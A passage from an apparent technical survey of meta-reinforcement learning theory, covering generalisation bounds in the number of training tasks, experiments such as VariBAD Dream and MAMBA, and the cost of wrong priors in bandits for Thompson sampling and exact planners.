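The bandwidth $h$ is the width of each curve. If it is too small, the estimate has a spike at every training angle and almost nothing in between, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs real differences between likely and unlikely angles. The error from blurring is proportional to $h^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1 and measures how smooth the true density is ($\alpha = 1$ means that its slope is bounded). The error from having only $n$ samples is proportional to $\sqrt{\log n / (n h^d)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters that describe a task. The two errors are equal when $h = (\log n / n)^{1/(2\alpha+d)}$, which is the best choice of bandwidth up to a constant.

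Combining this with Lemma 3 gives Theorem 6. With probability at least $1 - 1/n$ over the draw of the training tasks,

$$\text{regret} \le 2\, C_{\max}\, T\, |\Theta|\, C_d \left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + d}}$$

Here $|\Theta|$ is the volume of the space of possible tasks ($\pi$ for the half-circle), and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on the dimension $d$ and the density but not on $n$. Such results are called PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. The policy is probably close to optimal, but it may not be if the sample is unlucky.

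The dimension has a very large effect. The table gives the last factor of the bound for $\alpha = 1$ without the constants, and the last column also ignores the logarithm.

| Dimension $d$ | 1,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks | Increase in tasks needed to halve the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 128 times |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 4,096 times |

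To bring the factor down to 0.19 in ten dimensions would take about ten billion tasks. In one dimension it takes a thousand.

The constants are large too. For the half-circle, $C_1$ is at least 29.6, even under the most favourable assumption about the density's slope. With 1,000 training tasks, the bound is then about 35 times the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. It falls below that loss only at about 120 million tasks.

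Strictly, the theorem does not cover the uniform density on the half-circle, because this density isn't smooth at the ends, where it drops abruptly to zero. KDE gives about half the true density there, however many tasks there are. This does little harm, because Lemma 3 only needs the L1 error to be small. The affected stretch gets shorter as $h$ shrinks, so its contribution to that error goes to zero.

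If there are finitely many tasks, no smoothing is necessary, because the agent can estimate each task's probability by how often it occurs in training. For the 21 goal cells of the grid, the corresponding bound guarantees a regret of at most 48% of the maximum after 1,000 draws and 16% after 10,000. This bound is again very cautious, since a sample of 100 random draws would miss on average only 0.16 of the 21 cells.

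### Training a stable policy instead

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, had already proved bounds for the same problem without estimating the prior. They train a policy with memory directly on the sampled tasks and add a penalty that makes training more stable.

A learning method is stable if leaving out any one training task hardly changes how well the resulting policy performs. The policy would do about as well on that task without having trained on it, so the method cannot rely on memorising the task. Because a task left out of training is like a new one, the training score is a fair estimate of the score on new tasks.

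Without a penalty, training can be very unstable. Suppose 50 training tasks favour turning left at a junction and 50 favour turning right. Removing one task then decides whether the best policy always turns left or always turns right. Tamar and colleagues add a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the L2 norm of the action probabilities, which is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and about 0.71 for one that chooses evenly between two actions. The penalty favours less extreme policies, which change gradually as tasks are added or removed.

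A short argument shows how gradual the change is. Let $x$ be the distance between the policies trained with and without one of the $n$ tasks. The penalty makes the training objective rise by at least $\lambda x^2$ at a distance $x$ from its minimum. But the two policies minimise objectives that differ in only one of $n$ terms, so the rise can be at most $\beta x / n$, where $\beta$ limits how fast the cost in a single task can change with the policy. Together these give

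$$\lambda x^2 \le \frac{\beta x}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \le \frac{\beta}{\lambda n}$$

The difficult part was proving the first inequality, because the usual proofs of stability require a convex (bowl-shaped) objective and the objective in reinforcement learning is not convex.

A larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable but moves the policy further from the optimum. The regret bound therefore has a stability term proportional to $1/(\lambda\sqrt{n})$ and a second term proportional to $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ proportional to $n^{-1/4}$ balances the two, and the bound then shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/4}$. The bound in Theorem 6 shrinks at this rate for $d = 2$, faster for $d = 1$ and more slowly in every higher dimension.

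However, the constant in front of $n^{-1/4}$ can grow like $q^T$, where $q$ is the largest ratio between two tasks' probabilities of the same outcome after the same action. For $T = 100$, $q^T$ is about 14,000 when $q = 1.1$ and about $10^{30}$ when $q = 2$. The bound in Theorem 6 grows only in proportion to $T$.

For $q$ to be finite, every transition and cost that is possible in one task must be possible in all of them. The half-circle does not meet this condition, because a robot at a given point is certain to get the reward in some tasks and certain not to in others. Adding a little noise to every transition, as Tamar and colleagues suggest, would make $q$ finite but leave $q^T$ huge. If each step in the 25-cell grid had a 1% chance of producing a random next cell and one of two rewards, $q$ would be about 5,000, and $q^T$ would be about $10^{55}$ for a single episode of 15 steps.

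A guarantee about every possible task still needs some condition of this kind, because training cannot teach the agent what to do in situations that a test task can produce but no training task can. For finitely many tasks, Tamar and colleagues avoid the exponential constant and obtain a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, but the bound gets worse if one of the tasks is rare. The counting method of Rimon and colleagues improves the rate to about $n^{-1/2}$ and has no penalty for rare tasks. For continuous families, they conclude that their method is better when the dimension is low and the horizon long, and that Tamar and colleagues' is better when the horizon is short and $q$ is finite.

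### Using structure in the task distribution

The dimension in Theorem 6 is the number of values used to describe a task, which can be much larger than the number of ways tasks actually differ. A full table of transition and cost probabilities for the 25-cell grid, with five actions and two possible rewards, has 3,375 entries. With so many dimensions, the bound is useless for any realistic number of tasks.

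Rimon and colleagues therefore extend their result to tasks that vary mainly in a few directions. They reduce the $d$ numbers to $d'$ with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the sampled tasks vary most. They apply KDE to the $d'$ numbers and convert the result back to the original description. Their Theorem 9 bounds the regret by the sum of two terms. The first is the bound of Theorem 6 with $d'$ in place of $d$. The second bounds the loss from using PCA and grows with $T^2$, because small errors in a task's description can affect every step. Part of the second term shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, but the part due to real variation in the dropped directions remains.

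PCA works well for goals along a straight diagonal corridor, for example, because the distance along the corridor can replace each goal's two coordinates. It does not work for goals on a half-circle described by their two coordinates, because no straight line contains a half-circle. Reducing the two coordinates to one angle requires a non-linear method, such as a neural network.

A task may also have many dimensions because it consists of several smaller tasks. *MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot that has to solve a series of problems whose details are independent of each other. If each of ten rooms hides a goal at an unknown distance along one wall, the whole task has ten dimensions. Estimating a single prior for the whole task would give the poor rate in the last row of the table, but the agent can estimate ten one-dimensional priors instead. When the parts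 are independent, the L1 error of the whole prior is at most the sum of the errors of the parts, so by Lemma 3 the bound grows at most in proportion to the number of rooms. The exponent depends only on the room with the most dimensions, so halving the error takes about 8 times as many tasks instead of 4,096.

This requires the rooms to be independent. If the goal tended to be on the same side in every room, ten separate priors would leave out this connection, and the agent would search each room without using what it had found in the others.

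Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues tested a related idea with MAMBA, an agent based on Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. At every step, VariBAD's decoder predicts the whole trial, including rooms the agent has not reached yet, while MAMBA predicts only one step ahead. Both were tested in a series of small rooms, each with a goal in one corner. With three rooms, VariBAD scored 158.7 and MAMBA 156.2. With six rooms, VariBAD scored −11.0 and MAMBA 94.5.

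MAMBA differs from VariBAD in many other ways, so Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues also tried a version of VariBAD that predicts only the ten steps around the present. With five rooms, this version averaged 15.1, compared with 0.9 for the standard one, but its results varied widely across only four runs. The paper also reports a gain with four rooms, but its tables are inconsistent about which version scored higher. Local prediction seems to help somewhat, although most of MAMBA's advantage must come from something else. None of these experiments varied the number of training tasks, so they do not test the bound.

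### Training on dreamed goals

Rimon, Tamar and Adler tested density estimation with deep networks by adding it to VariBAD. The agent does not know the angle of a training task, so the task code from the end of a trial takes the angle's place. Their method, VariBAD Dream, has four steps:

1. Train ordinary VariBAD for 5,000 iterations, so that the codes become informative.
2. Collect the final codes from the training tasks and estimate their density with KDE.
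3. Draw new codes from this density. For each one, the decoder predicts the reward at every position, which produces an imaginary "dream" task.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of real and dream tasks, and update the density as the codes change.

Rimon and colleagues drew a fixed set of 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals at the start, instead of a fresh goal for every trial. They repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds and tested the agents on 50 other goals.

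The table also gives a rough measure of how well the training goals cover the half-circle. In the version of the task that MAMBA uses, the half-circle has a radius of 1 and the robot gets a reward when it is within 0.2 of the goal. If the sizes were the same here, the middle column would give the share of new goals, averaged over random samples, that a robot would miss if it visited only the exact positions of the training goals.

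| Training goals | New goals out of reach | Effect of adding dream tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | None; both methods failed on new goals |
| 20 | 8% | Modestly higher return |
| 30 | 2% | Modestly higher return |
| 40 | 0.7% | None; VariBAD was already near-optimal |

Dream tasks can fill small gaps between training goals. Ten goals were apparently too sparse for the network to learn what lay between them, and 40 left almost no gaps to fill.

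The kind of smoothing also matters. Rimon and colleagues compared KDE with mixup, which creates a dream task from a weighted average of several codes. Mixup led to lower returns with 20 and 30 goals, and its dream tasks looked less realistic. It probably did worse because the average of several points on a half-circle lies inside it, where there are never any goals, while KDE stays close to the tasks the agent has met.

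### When many tasks are not enough

The exponential constant in Tamar and colleagues' bound reflects a real difficulty in some problems, not just a weakness of their proof. They describe a family of $2^T$ tasks in which the agent passes through $T$ steps and only the last action has a cost. Each task has its own $T$-digit binary number, and the states along the way reveal its digits with high probability. The best last action depends on this number, but no pattern links the two, as in the building whose rooms are numbered at random.

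Even $2^T$ training tasks are not enough for an agent that only minimises its average training cost. The sample contains repeats, so it misses about 37% of the tasks if all are equally likely. For $T = 20$, that is nearly 400,000 out of about a million. On these tasks, the agent can read the number but has never learned which action goes with it. Without assumptions about how tasks resemble each other, the number of training tasks needed must therefore grow exponentially with the horizon.

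This problem would be easy if the agent had more episodes in the test task. The cost of its last action in the first episode tells it which action is right, so with $k$ episodes it can go wrong only in the first. Tamar and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent with several episodes might need far fewer training tasks if it is trained with penalties designed to encourage exploration, but they leave the question open.

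Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, also find that experience in the test task can replace knowledge of the prior. They measure regret relative to the policy that would be optimal if the task were known, summed over many test episodes. For some families of tasks, even an agent that knows the task distribution exactly can reduce this regret in the long run by at most a factor of 16 compared with a suitable algorithm that doesn't know it. The prior helps most at the start, when the agent knows little about its new task. For tests with a limited number of episodes, Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a small set of good policies in training and eliminates the unsuitable ones during the test. Its regret does not depend on the number of states and actions.

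Ye and colleagues prove that about $\log \mathcal{N} / \epsilon^2$ training tasks are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best average return without any experience in the test task, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of policies needed to approximate every possible policy closely. This bound looks much better than those above because it applies only to memoryless policies, whose choices depend on the state and the step number. In the 25-cell grid with 15 steps, such a policy has to choose an action in 375 situations. A policy with memory may act differently after each of up to $10^{36}$ histories. An agent that can search systematically thus has far more policies to choose from, and a general guarantee for it needs many more tasks.

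Tasks can also be hard to learn from when they are very similar. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) measures efficiency by how many actions the agent tries and does not count training tasks. It considers tasks with nearly the same rewards and transitions, in which a single policy gets close to the best return in every task. In the worst case, no algorithm can find a good policy efficiently, although each task on its own is easy to solve. Efficient learning can be achieved if the tasks share the same deterministic transitions and one policy is nearly optimal from every state, not just from the starting state. Without this stronger condition, the best action may differ between tasks once the agent leaves the shared policy's path.

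### What the bounds leave out

Forty training goals were enough for VariBAD on the half-circle, whereas Theorem 6 gives no guarantee below about 120 million. Part of the difference arises because moving along the half-circle is a good search under almost any prior that covers it, so a rough estimate of the prior is enough. The theorem also has to cover task families in which a small error in the prior leads to the wrong policy.

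The rest probably comes from the networks. The theorems assume that the agent finds the exact optimum for its training tasks or its estimated prior. No deep network does, and this can help. Tamar and colleagues note that gradient descent acts as a kind of regularisation in supervised learning, and they expect something similar here. An exact optimiser with 40 sampled angles and no smoothing could treat every other angle as impossible, but a network tends to respond similarly to similar inputs. The bounds have no term for this, so they cannot predict that VariBAD would need 40 goals or that PPO would need up to 10,000 Procgen levels. They are more useful for comparing problems, since they show that extra dimensions can greatly increase the number of training tasks needed and that independent sub-tasks need not.

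Newer work tries to obtain bounds small enough to be informative. One approach, PAC-Bayes, bounds the average return of a distribution over policies in terms of how far training has moved that distribution from one chosen in advance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites experiments on bandits in which such bounds were much tighter than classical ones when the good policies were close together. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) obtained informative guarantees for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used deep learning algorithm, on several simulated control tasks. However, their bound addresses the dependence between successive steps of experience, not the number of training tasks.

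Outside reinforcement learning, the number of tasks can matter less. *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves that a network trained on $M$ independent statistical problems has an excess error of order $1/M$, up to factors that depend on the network's complexity and the confidence level. The proof uses the fact that, under squared error, the network's results on individual problems approach the optimal ones as its average error approaches the optimum. Returns do not generally have this property. Two robots that search the half-circle from opposite ends have the same average return, but their returns differ greatly for almost every goal.

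*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound for meta-reinforcement learning with a term for how strongly the learned policy depends on the particular training tasks. This term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but the bound stays above zero even with infinitely many tasks, because the agent still has to adapt to each new one. Another term measures the mismatch between the training and test distributions, and adding more tasks from the training distribution does not reduce it.

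## Bandit problems with a right and a wrong prior

The cost of training on tasks from the wrong distribution is easiest to calculate in bandit problems, some of which have exact solutions.

A bandit is a task with only one state. At each step the agent chooses among several actions, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. Choosing an arm doesn't affect later rewards, so only the agent's belief changes between steps. A task is a set of average rewards, one for each arm, and the prior is a distribution over such sets.

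Suppose arm 1 gives one point with a known probability of 0.55. Arm 2 also gives one point, but its probability is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent with a single pull should choose arm 1, since arm 2 gives only 0.5 points on average. An agent with two pulls should start with arm 2. If it yields a point, its estimated probability rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to arm 1. The expected total is $0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac23 + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108$, slightly more than the 1.10 from pulling arm 1 twice.

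### Networks compared with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether recurrent networks learn this kind of behaviour from training alone. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. In a prediction task, the network receives a random sequence, such as the tosses of a biased coin, and at each step gives probabilities for the next observation. Every episode had 20 steps, with hidden values drawn afresh from a fixed prior at the start. The networks trained for 10 million steps on the prediction tasks and 100 million on the bandits, with ten runs per task.

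An exact agent needs very little memory for these tasks. For a coin with a uniform prior, it counts heads and tails, starting from one imaginary toss of each. For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues computed a Gittins index for each arm, a number that combines the arm's estimated reward with the value of learning more about it. The agent pulls the arm with the highest index. This rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the pulls go on forever and rewards are discounted, so the agent used as the benchmark in the 20-step bandits may be slightly suboptimal.

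By the end of training, the networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact agents in their predictions and in the rewards they earned. The ten runs differed early in training but ended with nearly the same behaviour. The networks also handled 30-step episodes, although they had trained on 20-step ones.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared the agents' internal computations by translating the states of each agent into those of the other. They also checked whether the second agent produced the same outputs from the translated states. The exact agent could stand in for the trained networks very well, but the reverse often worked less well, probably because the networks distinguished between histories that give the exact agent the same counts, such as heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads. Kuo and colleagues later made the same comparison with RL², and there too the reverse often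 worked less well.

The networks' states consisted of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, while the exact agents needed only two to four. After training, 88% to 97% of the variation in a network's state lay along as many directions as the exact agent needed numbers. This is weak evidence that the networks had found the same compact summary, because the share was already 93% to 98% before training. The outputs are better evidence, since untrained networks did not reproduce the exact agents' outputs.

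Networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a window of recent steps, did much worse when the window was short. With a window as long as the episode, they nearly matched the recurrent networks in some tasks but not in others.

### Why training leads to Bayes' rule

The experiments tested a theoretical argument from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), by Ortega, Wang and colleagues. As Mikulik and colleagues summarise it, training on sampled tasks maximises an estimate of the quantity that defines the Bayes-optimal policy. The estimate is the average return over training episodes, each of which uses a task drawn from the distribution $p$. With enough episodes, this average approaches the expected return when $p$ is the prior. The policy with memory that maximises this expected return is Bayes-optimal by definition.

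Suppose the coin's bias is uniformly distributed across episodes. The next toss is then heads in three fifths of the episodes that begin heads, heads, tails. As with the belief network that learned from goal labels in the grid, the average loss is lowest when the network's probability matches this share. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since adding the prior's imaginary head and tail to the two heads and one tail observed makes counts of 3 and 2. The network has learned to apply the rule without being given the rule, the prior or any coin's bias.

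Mikulik and colleagues name two conditions, that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it. Their tasks were small enough for both to hold, but RL²'s trouble with the oracle arm shows that training can miss the optimal policy even in a fairly simple bandit. The argument also needs a large supply of tasks from $p$, because a few fixed tasks produce a different average. The average includes only histories that occur in training, so it does not constrain what the network does after any other history.

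If these conditions hold, the training distribution becomes the agent's prior, whether or not the researcher intended it. One of the prediction tasks used coins that mostly land tails, with a prior equivalent to one imaginary head and five imaginary tails. After three heads in a row, an agent trained on these coins should give heads a probability of 4/9, while an agent trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases should give 4/5. If the real coins follow the uniform distribution, the first agent is badly wrong. After 100 tosses with 80 heads, the two agents would give 0.76 and 0.79, and the difference would hardly matter.

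### What a wrong prior costs Thompson sampling

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) work out how much reward an agent can lose because its prior is wrong. Their main result is about Thompson sampling, the name for posterior sampling in bandits, where the agent draws a new task from its belief at every step.

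Let the tasks come from the true prior $P$, and let $R(P)$ be the expected total reward of Thompson sampling that uses $P$. Let $R(P')$ be its reward on the same tasks when it uses the wrong prior $P'$. $H$ is the number of steps, TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, and $B$ is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of the best and worst arm in a task. Then

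$$|R(P) - R(P')| \le 2 H^2 \cdot \text{TV} \cdot B$$

The bound holds for any two priors and any number of arms, and almost unchanged for POMDPs. It measures the loss relative to Thompson sampling with the right prior, not relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. The proof has four steps:

1. After the same history, the beliefs of the two agents differ by at most 2·TV on average. In single cases they can be much further apart. If $P$ gives a rare task probability 0.01 and $P'$ gives it none, an observation that only this task can produce makes one agent certain and leaves the other without a valid belief. But this happens in only one task in a hundred.
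2. Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from its belief, so the probabilities with which the two agents choose each arm differ by no more than their beliefs.
3. Over $H$ steps, the probability that the two agents' histories differ at all is at most $2H \cdot \text{TV}$, if the agents share their random draws as far as possible.
4. If the histories do differ, the agents' rewards can differ by up to $B$ at each of the $H$ steps. Multiplying $HB$ by the probability from step 3 gives the bound.

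With TV = 0.01 and $B = 1$, Thompson sampling loses at most 2 points out of 10 when $H = 10$. At $H = 50$ the bound reaches 50, the most the agent could lose, so it is uninformative for $H \geq 50$.

### An arm that gives the answer away

The loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with an example that they call "rather contrived". One of $N$ ordinary arms, chosen at random, gives a reward of almost 1, and the rest give almost nothing. An extra arm gives a reward of exactly 1 with a small probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise it gives a tiny reward whose size reveals which ordinary arm is the good one. The wrong prior differs from the right one only in leaving out the possibility that the extra arm gives 1, so the total variation distance between them is $\epsilon$.

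With the right prior, Thompson sampling has a probability $\epsilon$ at each step of drawing a task in which the extra arm is best. It then pulls the extra arm, usually finds that it pays almost nothing, and learns from the payment where the good arm is. From then on it earns almost 1 per step. With the wrong prior, it never thinks that the extra arm could be best and never pulls it. It keeps guessing among the ordinary arms, and if $N$ is much larger than $H$ it almost never finds the good one. The difference in reward is about

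$$\epsilon\,\big[(H-1) + (H-2) + \dots + 1\big] \approx \frac{\epsilon H^2}{2}$$

This is a quarter of the upper bound. For $H = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and a million ordinary arms, the agent with the right prior earns about half a point more.

A wrong prior can also help Thompson sampling. Suppose the extra arm never pays 1, but the agent thinks it might. This mistaken belief leads the agent to pull the arm that reveals the answer, so it earns about half a point more than it would with the right prior. This is possible because Thompson sampling is not optimal even with the right prior.

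### Why an exact planner loses less

An exact planner, which follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its own prior, would do far better in the same example. Under either prior, it pulls the extra arm on the first step for the information, just as the best agent pulls the oracle arm, and then earns almost 1 on each of the other 99 steps. The wrong prior matters only if the extra arm gives a reward of 1, which that prior rules out, so the planner could then do anything. It would lose at most 99 points, and this happens with probability 0.0001, so the average loss is at most about 0.01 points.

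The general bound follows from the three steps behind Lemma 3 in the previous section, with a smaller constant. If all rewards lie within a range of width $B$, replacing one prior by the other changes a fixed policy's average return by at most $\text{TV} \cdot H \cdot B$. The regret is at most twice this amount:

$$\text{regret} \le 2 \cdot \text{TV} \cdot H \cdot B$$

The table compares the two bounds for TV = 0.01 and $B = 1$.

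| Steps | Largest possible loss | Bound for Thompson sampling | Bound for the exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 |

The planner's bound stays at 2% of the largest possible loss however long the episode lasts. Its proof relies on the planner's policy being the best one for the prior it uses. Thompson sampling's policy is not the best one for its prior, so a small change in the prior can change its return a lot. The proof for Thompson sampling has to compare the two agents step by step. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances they have to diverge, and the other from the return lost once they have diverged.

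The planner's actions can be less stable than those of Thompson sampling. If two arms are almost equally good, a tiny change in the prior can switch the planner completely from one to the other, but this does little harm because the arms are so close in value.

Exact planning is feasible only in small problems. If a policy is within $\Delta$ of the best return for its own prior, its regret is at most $2 \cdot \text{TV} \cdot H \cdot B + \Delta$ by the same argument. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained seem to have a small $\Delta$ on their bandits, but $\Delta$ could be large in harder tasks.

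Simchowitz and colleagues also tested planning in a bandit with 20 arms, 10 steps and 16 possible tasks. Four tasks had a probability of 9/40 each, and the other twelve had a probability of 1/120 each. Each task had its own best arm. The remaining four arms always gave low rewards, but pulling them could identify the task. Thompson sampling with the right prior began with one of the four arms most likely to be best. With a wrong, uniform prior, it was equally likely to begin with any of the 16 arms that could be best. It never pulled an identifying arm under either prior.

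Knowledge gradient, an algorithm that looks one step ahead to estimate how much each arm would reveal, began with an identifying arm under both priors. With the right prior it almost always chose the arm that distinguishes the four likely tasks, and it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling. The theory could not have predicted this, because the two priors are 0.65 apart, which is too far for either bound to be informative. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is also $n$ times larger for algorithms that draw $n$ samples from the belief at each step, and the corresponding factor for knowledge gradient in this test is 4,600. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that makes the bound informative only when the priors are less than about 0.00001 apart. Looking ahead may make an algorithm more sensitive to its prior in the worst case, although it helped a great deal in this test.

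### Learning the prior from earlier bandits

An agent that meets many bandits can estimate the prior from them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for common types of prior, the number of training tasks needed grows as $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the error the agent can accept. If the horizon doubles, an exact planner must halve this error to guarantee the same total loss, which takes four times as many tasks. Thompson sampling must reduce the error to a quarter, which takes sixteen times as many.

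To learn the right prior, the agent has to pull an arm at least twice in each training task. Suppose that an arm gives a reward with probability 1/2 in every task, or that it always gives a reward in half the tasks and never does in the others. In both cases, half of all first pulls give a reward. The agent can tell the cases apart by pulling the arm again in the same task, because in the second case the second pull always has the same result as the first.

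Performance also depends on how much of the prior the agent learns. In another experiment, a bandit had six arms in two groups of three, and the rewards within each group tended to be high or low together. An agent that learned the arms' average rewards and these correlations from 5,000 episodes of random pulls did almost as well as one with the right prior. The performance of an agent that learned only the averages levelled off much lower.

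### A grain of truth

A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the true task a positive probability, however small. With enough evidence, the agent can then recover from a wrong prior. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this helps little when the agent has only a few steps. Their example is a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves.

Suppose one of 20 arms always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. In training, the good arm was nearly always among the first five, so the agent gives these a total probability of 0.99 and the other fifteen 0.01. In the new task, the good arm is one of the fifteen. The agent tries the first five arms, finds that they pay nothing, and by Bayes' rule gives each of the others a probability of 1/15.

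If the episode has 10 steps, the agent has only five pulls left and averages 1 point. An agent that had searched the fifteen arms from the start would average 3.7. If the episode has 100 steps, the first agent averages 88 points and the second would average 93. The wrong prior therefore lowers the average score by about a quarter of the maximum in the short episode and a twentieth in the long one.

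When rewards are noisy, recovering from a wrong prior takes longer if the prior gives the true task a smaller probability. If each observation is twice as likely under the true task as under the alternative, ten observations multiply the odds in favour of the true task by 1,024. This raises a prior probability of one in a thousand to about even odds, and twenty observations do the same for one in a million.

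But the agent also has to choose the actions that would produce the evidence. Suppose arm 1 is known to give a point with probability 0.5. The agent thinks arm 2 gives a point with probability 0.4, but assigns a 0.001 chance to the true value, 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.95$, pulling arm 2 first loses about 0.1 points on average. The expected gain in later rewards is at most $0.001 \times 0.3 \times 19$, or about 0.006 points. The exact planner therefore never pulls arm 2, so it learns nothing about it and stays with the worse arm forever. Thompson sampling would pull arm 2 after about 1,000 steps on average. A planner that didn't discount would also try it if it had enough steps left. The planner's choice depends on how far ahead it plans, so running it for longer does not help.

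### A bound with a separate term for shift

The bounds so far compare two priors and take no account of how the agent learned its own. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, instead bounds the expected generalisation gap of an agent trained on $n$ tasks. Let $P$ be the distribution of training tasks and $Q$ that of test tasks. Let $\theta$ be what the agent learns from all the training tasks $M_1, \dots, M_n$ together, and $\phi_i$ its policy after adapting to task $M_i$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Then

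$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2 I(\theta; M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i; M_i \,|\, \theta)}\,\right]$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures the task-distribution shift, the second how much the agent's general knowledge reveals about the particular training tasks, and the third how much each adapted policy reveals about its own task. As the previous section explained, only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

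Suppose all test tasks are equally likely and training covers 90% of them evenly. Each covered task is then $1/0.9$ times as likely in training as in the test, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$. The shift term is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.105} \approx 0.46$, or 46% of the largest possible return.

A simpler argument gives a much smaller bound than the shift term. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, so the average return of any fixed policy changes by at most 10% of the maximum. A trained policy counts as fixed even if it adapts to new tasks, because its way of adapting no longer changes. The 10% could therefore replace the shift term, with the other two terms covering the rest of the gap. With 99% coverage, the shift term is 14% of the maximum and the total variation bound is 1%. With less than about 61% coverage, the shift term alone exceeds the maximum.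 Pinsker's inequality implies that the shift term is always at least twice the total variation bound.

It can even be infinite whenever training includes tasks that never occur in the test, although practising on them may be harmless. Liu gives a separate bound for tests on a subset of the training tasks. This bound suggests that adding training tasks unrelated to the subset may not help and could make the guarantee worse.

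Liu argues that the KL divergence has the advantage of splitting into parts for the starting states, the transitions and the rewards. If only the rewards differ between training and test, only the reward part is above zero, whereas total variation gives a single number for the whole task. This may help to identify what has changed, but the bound as a whole is rarely informative. If an adapted policy reveals which of two equally likely tasks it was made for, the third term is $\sqrt{2 \ln 2} \approx 1.18$, already more than the maximum. An agent that adapts usefully will often reveal at least this much.

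### A task outside the support

All these bounds are about averages. An average loss of 10% could mean losing a tenth of the return in every task or all of it in one task out of ten. An exact planner trained on 90% of the tasks learns a policy that is optimal on average for those tasks, so its entire average loss comes from the missing 10%. It may earn nothing in any one of the missing tasks, and the average doesn't help someone who always needs the agent for such a task.

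The theory does not specify what the agent should do when its prior lacks a grain of truth. If the agent in the example with 20 arms had given the last fifteen a probability of exactly zero, it would have no valid belief after finding the first five empty, because Bayes' rule would require it to divide zero by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the belief to be any distribution in such cases. A neural network still selects an arm, but its choice depends on how it happens to generalise from other histories, since no training episode contained this one.

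### Training agents to notice what they don't know

A Bayes-optimal agent treats a poorly founded prior the same as a well-founded one. If it believes that an arm gives a reward half the time, it expects the same from the next pull whether that belief comes from a thousand pulls or from a guess. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) call this ambiguity neutrality in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. They distinguish ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown, from risk, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, as in roulette.

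They explain the difference with two transparent boxes of coloured marbles. The agent chooses a box and receives the payoff of a marble drawn from it at random. The average payoff of the left box is known to be 0, while the right box contains blue marbles whose payoff is unknown. If the agent assumes that a blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or 1, it is indifferent between the boxes. An ambiguity-averse agent keeps several priors instead of combining them into one, and values each action $a$ by the worst of them:

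$$Q(a) = \min_{p \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\text{reward of } a\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of priors. If blue marbles pay −1 under one of them, the agent chooses the left box. As the agent learns more about the payoffs, the priors become more similar, and the rule eventually gives the same choices as Bayes' rule with a single prior.

No single prior can produce this behaviour in general. Suppose a box contains red and green marbles in unknown proportions, and someone prefers a bet on a fair coin toss to a bet on drawing red from the box. If they have a single prior, they must think red has a probability below 1/2. Green must then have a probability above 1/2, so they should prefer a bet on green to the coin toss. Daniel Ellsberg argued that many people would prefer the coin toss to either bet on the box.

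Grau-Moya and colleagues train agents to respond to ambiguity by changing what the agents experience during training. Each agent also meets unfamiliar situations and receives the output of an ensemble, which plays the role of the set of priors. The ensemble's members tend to disagree about anything new. The agent learns from the results how best to act when they disagree, so it needs no built-in rule such as "assume the worst". The researchers report that agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity in simple decision problems.

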